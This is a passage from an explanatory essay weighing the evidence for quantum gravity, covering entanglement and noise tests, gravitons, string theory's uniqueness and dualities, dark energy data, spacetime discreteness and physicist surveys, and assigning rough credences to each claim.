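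But these wafers were about 760 million times heavier than the masses in Bose's proposal, and they were not in a superposition. In January 2026, a Vienna group reported that it had put clusters of sodium atoms into superpositions, but each cluster weighed around 3 × 10⁻²² kilograms, about 30 million times less than Bose's masses. The entanglement test needs an object between these extremes that is light enough to keep in a superposition and heavy enough to exert measurable gravity.

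Physicists have also tested how quantum matter responds to gravity. Xinhua's *Researchers observes gravity's predicted quantum phase* (2026) reports an experiment that split the wave of each ultracold atom into two paths, one held still and the other in free fall. The phase difference between the paths matched the prediction of Einstein's equivalence principle. The researchers noted that this does not show that gravity itself is quantum, since the Earth's field could be entirely classical.

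Searching for the noise that classical gravity implies may give results sooner. *Minimal noise in non-quantized gravity* (Fabiano, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much noise a theory must add if gravity never entangles anything. The calculation assumes that Newton's law holds on average, and that the theory has the usual symmetries of slow-moving bodies and no memory of earlier states. For masses a millimetre apart, the threshold is about a thousand times below the noise level reached by LISA Pathfinder, a spacecraft that tracked two freely falling metal cubes. If an experiment measured noise below this threshold, gravity would have to be able to entangle masses.

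Braccini and colleagues, who include both Bose and Oppenheim, consider a loophole in which a classical theory reduces the noise by smearing matter, so that each particle exerts gravity as if it were spread over a small region. They prove that, in a broad class of classical theories, masses that a flat sheet could separate become entangled only if this smearing weakens the gravity between them by at least 84%. A force measurement accurate to tens of percent at the same distance could therefore exclude the loophole. Given existing force measurements, they put the minimum noise about 100,000 times below LISA Pathfinder's level. This is lower than Fabiano and colleagues' figure because it allows for smearing.

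Until experiments test whether gravity is quantum, a credence of about 0.9 that it is seems defensible. Every other known force has a quantum description, gravity has a workable one at low energies, and the classical theories need random noise that nobody has seen. The best reason for doubt is that gravity, unlike the other forces, is the shape of the spacetime in which quantum systems evolve, so success with those forces may be a poor guide. Rovelli and Penington's credence of 0.9998 is hard to justify before any experiment.

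Suppose a good experiment has a 90% chance of seeing entanglement grow at the expected rate if gravity is quantum, and a 1% chance otherwise. That result would raise a credence of 0.9 that gravity is quantum to about 0.999, while its absence would lower the credence to about 0.48.

### Gravitons at low energy

If gravity is quantum, a weak gravitational wave should consist of gravitons, much as light consists of photons. Physicists can already calculate with gravitons at low energies by treating general relativity as an effective theory, accurate only down to some scale. Absorbing the infinities in these calculations would take infinitely many adjustable constants, but at low energies almost all of them have negligible effects, and the ones that accompany the infinities affect only what happens when masses practically touch. Gravitons also have a long-distance effect that does not depend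 on the unknown constants.

John Donoghue used this approach in 1994 to calculate a quantum correction to Newton's law, and later work corrected the numerical factor. The gravitational energy of masses M and m at a distance r is

V(r) = −(GMm/r) × [1 + 3G(M + m)/(rc²) + (41/10π) × Għ/(r²c³)]

The second term in the brackets is an ordinary correction from general relativity. The third is the quantum correction, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ at one metre. The best measurements of Newton's constant are accurate to about one part in 10⁵, so nobody will measure the quantum correction directly.

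The correction, like other low-energy effects of gravitons, should be the same whether the underlying theory is string theory, loop quantum gravity or something else. This makes gravitons far more credible than strings, but finding a graviton would not favour any of those theories.

Detecting a single graviton is extremely hard. Freeman Dyson estimated that the weakest wave LIGO could detect contains about 3 × 10³⁷ gravitons. Tony Rothman and Stephen Boughn calculated in 2006 that a perfectly efficient detector with the mass of Jupiter, orbiting close to a neutron star, would catch about one graviton every ten years. In 2024, Igor Pikovski and colleagues proposed a much smaller detector, a metal bar cooled to its lowest energy state. A strong wave from merging stars contains so many gravitons that the bar could have a fair chance of absorbing exactly one. The experimenters would watch for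 the bar's energy to jump by one unit and check whether LIGO had recorded a wave at the same moment.

Such a jump would be remarkable but would not prove that gravitons exist. A classical wave acting on a quantum bar can also make it jump by one unit, just as a classical light wave can knock single electrons out of a metal. Physicists needed subtler experiments to show that light itself comes in quanta, and they would need them for gravity too.

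Gravitons can exist only if gravity is quantum, and if it is, they probably exist. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that gravity is quantum, and of 0.95 in gravitons if it is, should have a credence of about 0.86 in gravitons. Gravitons could be real without being fundamental, just as phonons are real quanta of sound even though sound consists of moving atoms.

### Whether consistency singles out strings

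String theorists have recently strengthened the case that their theory is the only one of its kind. They study scattering amplitudes, numbers whose squares give the probability that colliding particles will fly apart in a particular way. In 1968, before anyone thought of strings, Gabriele Veneziano wrote down an amplitude of the form

A(s, t) = Γ(−s)Γ(−t)/Γ(−s − t)

where s and t measure the collision's energy and the angle at which the particles emerge, up to constants, and Γ extends the factorial to numbers other than integers. The formula implies an endless series of particles whose squared masses are evenly spaced, like the notes of a vibrating string.

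In 2025 Clifford Cheung, Grant Remmen and two colleagues derived amplitudes of this kind without assuming strings. They required collisions to become extremely weak at high energies and the amplitude to be zero in as few places as possible, and the string amplitudes followed. This is impressive because nothing in the assumptions involves a vibrating object.

The result helps the no-alternatives argument, but only for someone who accepts the assumptions. No one has observed that gravity follows the rules about where an amplitude may be zero. In 2023 Cheung and Remmen themselves constructed amplitudes with almost any chosen set of masses that behave well in many of the same ways, so slightly weaker assumptions allow rivals. The derivation also covers only weak interactions between a few particles. It does not determine how many dimensions there are or which of string theory's many possible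 worlds is ours.

### Dark energy and string theory

Some string theorists see support for their theory in new data about dark energy, which is whatever is making the expansion of the universe speed up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, an energy of empty space that never changes. But string theorists have found it difficult to derive a stable universe with a positive constant. In 2018 Cumrun Vafa and colleagues conjectured that no such universe is possible. If they are right, dark energy should change over time.

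The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps millions of galaxies, and its results in 2024 and 2025 hinted at such a change. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if dark energy is constant. Combined with one set of supernova data, the 2025 results favoured a w of about −0.75 today and below −1 in the past. The preference for a changing w was between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova data used, which is below the 5 sigma that physicists normally require for a discovery. Late in 2025, a recalibration of one supernova set reduced its figure from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma.

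In a 2024 survey by Chen and colleagues, 38% of respondents attributed the acceleration of cosmic expansion to a cosmological constant and 16% to a field that varies in time. A year later, Afshordi and colleagues found 24.0% for the constant and 25.9% for the varying field, and they suggest that DESI's results contributed to the difference. The two surveys reached different groups, so the change in percentages need not mean that many people changed their minds.

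Even if dark energy does vary, that would support string theory only modestly. Cosmologists proposed varying dark energy long before Vafa's conjecture, for reasons unrelated to string theory. The conjecture also has not been derived, and other string theorists have been building models with a positive cosmological constant since 2003. Suppose varying dark energy has a probability of 0.6 if string theory is right and 0.3 if it isn't. Establishing beyond doubt that dark energy varies would then raise a credence of 0.1 in string theory to about 0.18. The simplest varying fields also can't take w below −1, so theorists need additional ingredients, such as dark matter particles whose mass changes, to fit what DESI seems to have found.

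A related proposal by Vafa and colleagues would allow a more telling test. They suggest that one extra dimension is about a micrometre across, which would make gravity deviate from Newton's law at that distance. By 2020, torsion balances had confirmed the law only down to 52 micrometres. Finding the deviation would be strong evidence for an extra dimension, though not necessarily for strings. A null result at the micrometre scale would count against this scenario much more than against string theory in general.

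### Which of string theory's posits to believe in

String theory's dual descriptions can disagree about something as basic as the size of a dimension. Consider a string on a dimension that curls into a circle of radius R. The string can move around the circle, and quantum mechanics restricts its momentum to multiples of 1/R. It can also wind around the circle, and each turn stretches it and adds energy in proportion to R. If lengths are in units of the string's natural size, these two effects contribute to the square of its mass as follows:

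(n/R)² + (wR)²

where n counts units of momentum and w, here a whole number unrelated to dark energy, counts turns. Replacing R with 1/R and swapping n and w gives exactly the same masses. The rest of the physics matches too. A circle ten times the string's natural size and one a tenth of that size are therefore two descriptions of the same situation, and no experiment could show which is right.

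Other dualities go further. When its strings interact strongly, one version of ten-dimensional string theory becomes an eleven-dimensional theory with no strings among its basic objects. In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that certain string theories with gravity are equivalent to theories of particles without gravity in fewer dimensions. Physicists have not proved this in general, but it has passed a great many mathematical checks.

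If these dualities hold, equally good descriptions can differ in the size of a dimension, the number of dimensions and whether there are strings at all. Someone who believed only what the descriptions share would have to give up most of what people usually mean by saying the world is made of strings. Credence that strings are the basic constituents of matter should therefore be lower than credence in the theory's predictions. If 0.1 is reasonable for the theory's viability up to the Planck scale, a few hundredths would be reasonable for strings themselves, and the right attitude to both is to suspend judgement.

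### Whether space is discrete

Loop quantum gravity and causal set theory both imply that space or spacetime is not smooth at the Planck scale. In the late 1990s several physicists suggested that this graininess might slow light slightly, with more effect on high-energy photons because their wavelengths are shorter. In the simplest version, a photon of energy E that travels for a time T arrives late by roughly

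Δt ≈ (E/E_Planck) × T

The ratio is tiny, but light from distant explosions travels for billions of years. In May 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a photon of about 31 GeV from a gamma-ray burst whose light had travelled for some 7 billion years. Allowing for the expansion of the universe, the formula gives a delay of about 1.1 seconds for this photon. It arrived 0.86 seconds after the burst began, so it could not have been delayed that long unless it was emitted before the burst. Observations of an even brighter burst in October 2022, made at the LHAASO observatory in China, showed that any delay proportional to energy must be less than a tenth of the size given by the formula.

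Disbelief in this simple version is warranted, which is unusual for a claim in quantum gravity. But the result doesn't count against many other kinds of discreteness. If the delay depended on the square of E/E_Planck, a photon of 1,000 GeV from the 2022 burst would have arrived less than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds late, a delay no one could detect. Neither loop quantum gravity nor causal set theory clearly implies any delay.

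In 2003, Rovelli and Simone Speziale argued that a smallest area is compatible with special relativity, even though a moving observer might be expected to see it shrink. They compared area to the spin of an electron. Measuring the spin along any direction gives one of the same two values, and turning the apparatus changes only their probabilities. A moving observer could likewise find the same possible areas with different probabilities. Causal set theorists answer the objection differently, by scattering the elements of spacetime at random instead of arranging them in a grid. A random scatter has no preferred direction or state of motion, so it doesn't slow light as a grid could.

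Causal set theory has also produced something close to a successful prediction. Around 1990 Rafael Sorkin argued that if spacetime consists of N random elements, N should fluctuate by about √N, and that this would produce a cosmological constant of about 1/√N in Planck units. The observable universe has a spacetime volume of about 10²⁴⁴ in those units, which gives a constant of about 10⁻¹²². Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and the constant that fits this acceleration is about 3 × 10⁻¹²².

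Sorkin's prediction of the size of the cosmological constant deserves more attention than it usually gets, because most theorists at the time expected the constant to be zero. But Sorkin assumed that its average value is zero and did not predict its sign. He also relied on a rough argument about fluctuations, because causal set theory still lacks a complete quantum version from which to derive the result. The prediction is a reason to raise a low credence in the theory somewhat, but it does not test the theory as a whole.

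Loop quantum gravity has no comparable result, and nobody has yet shown that its network gives rise to smooth space. Discreteness deserves a higher credence than either theory, since some unknown discrete theory could also be right. A credence of perhaps 0.3 in discreteness would be reasonable, with 0.1 or less in each theory. These numbers are little more than guesses, and the evidence supports nothing stronger than suspended judgement.

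### What physicists themselves choose

Surveys offer a rough check on these assessments. Chen and colleagues asked the 151 registered participants at a black hole conference in Copenhagen for "the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity", and 85 completed the form. Of the 78 people who gave a single answer, 16 chose string theory, 6 chose asymptotic safety (a way of controlling gravity's infinities without strings), 5 chose loop quantum gravity and none chose causal sets. Seven said gravity is not quantum.

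Afshordi and colleagues asked readers of *Physics Magazine* and members of the American Physical Society a nearly identical question between July and September 2025. Causal sets received 2.8% and asymptotic safety 5.3%, and 28.7% had no opinion. Researchers who study gravity were much less likely than others to have no opinion.

| Answer | Copenhagen, 2024 | *Physics Magazine*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
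| Some named quantum theory | 31 | 699 |
| Gravity is not quantum | 7 | 295 |
| Share choosing a quantum theory, among these two groups | 82% | 70% |

Respondents could choose only one answer, and the quantum option was split into six theories, so the last row does not show what proportion of physicists think gravity is quantum. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in classical gravity and 0.1 in each of seven quantum theories should pick "gravity is not quantum", even though they think it is probably false. The figures do suggest that physicists disagree much more about which quantum theory is right than about whether one is needed.

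### The claims compared

The credences in this table are illustrative. They show which claims deserve more confidence than others, but a well-informed person could reasonably set most of them somewhat higher or lower.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Strongest argument for | Strongest argument against | Warranted attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity is quantum | No direct test; all other known forces are quantum | Classical theories need noise that nobody has seen | Gravity is the shape of spacetime, so other forces may be a poor guide | High credence, about 0.9, but not certainty |
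| Weak gravity comes in gravitons | No detection; a consistent low-energy theory | The theory works whatever happens at the Planck scale | Depends on gravity being quantum | High credence, slightly below the first claim |
| String theory is viable up to the Planck scale | Reproduces gravity; no distinctive test passed | Some general assumptions lead only to string amplitudes | Nobody has tested those assumptions at the Planck scale | Suspended judgement, about 0.1 |
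| Particles are made of strings in extra dimensions | None beyond the evidence for string theory | It is the most familiar reading of the theory | Dual descriptions disagree about what exists | Suspended judgement, a few hundredths |
| Space or spacetime is discrete | A rough prediction of the cosmological constant's size | Several independent approaches imply it | No complete discrete theory yet yields smooth spacetime | Suspended judgement, perhaps 0.3 |
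| Discreteness delays light in proportion to its energy, at the Planck scale | Gamma-ray bursts show no such delay | It was a natural first guess | Observations limit the delay to under a tenth of the predicted size | Disbelief |
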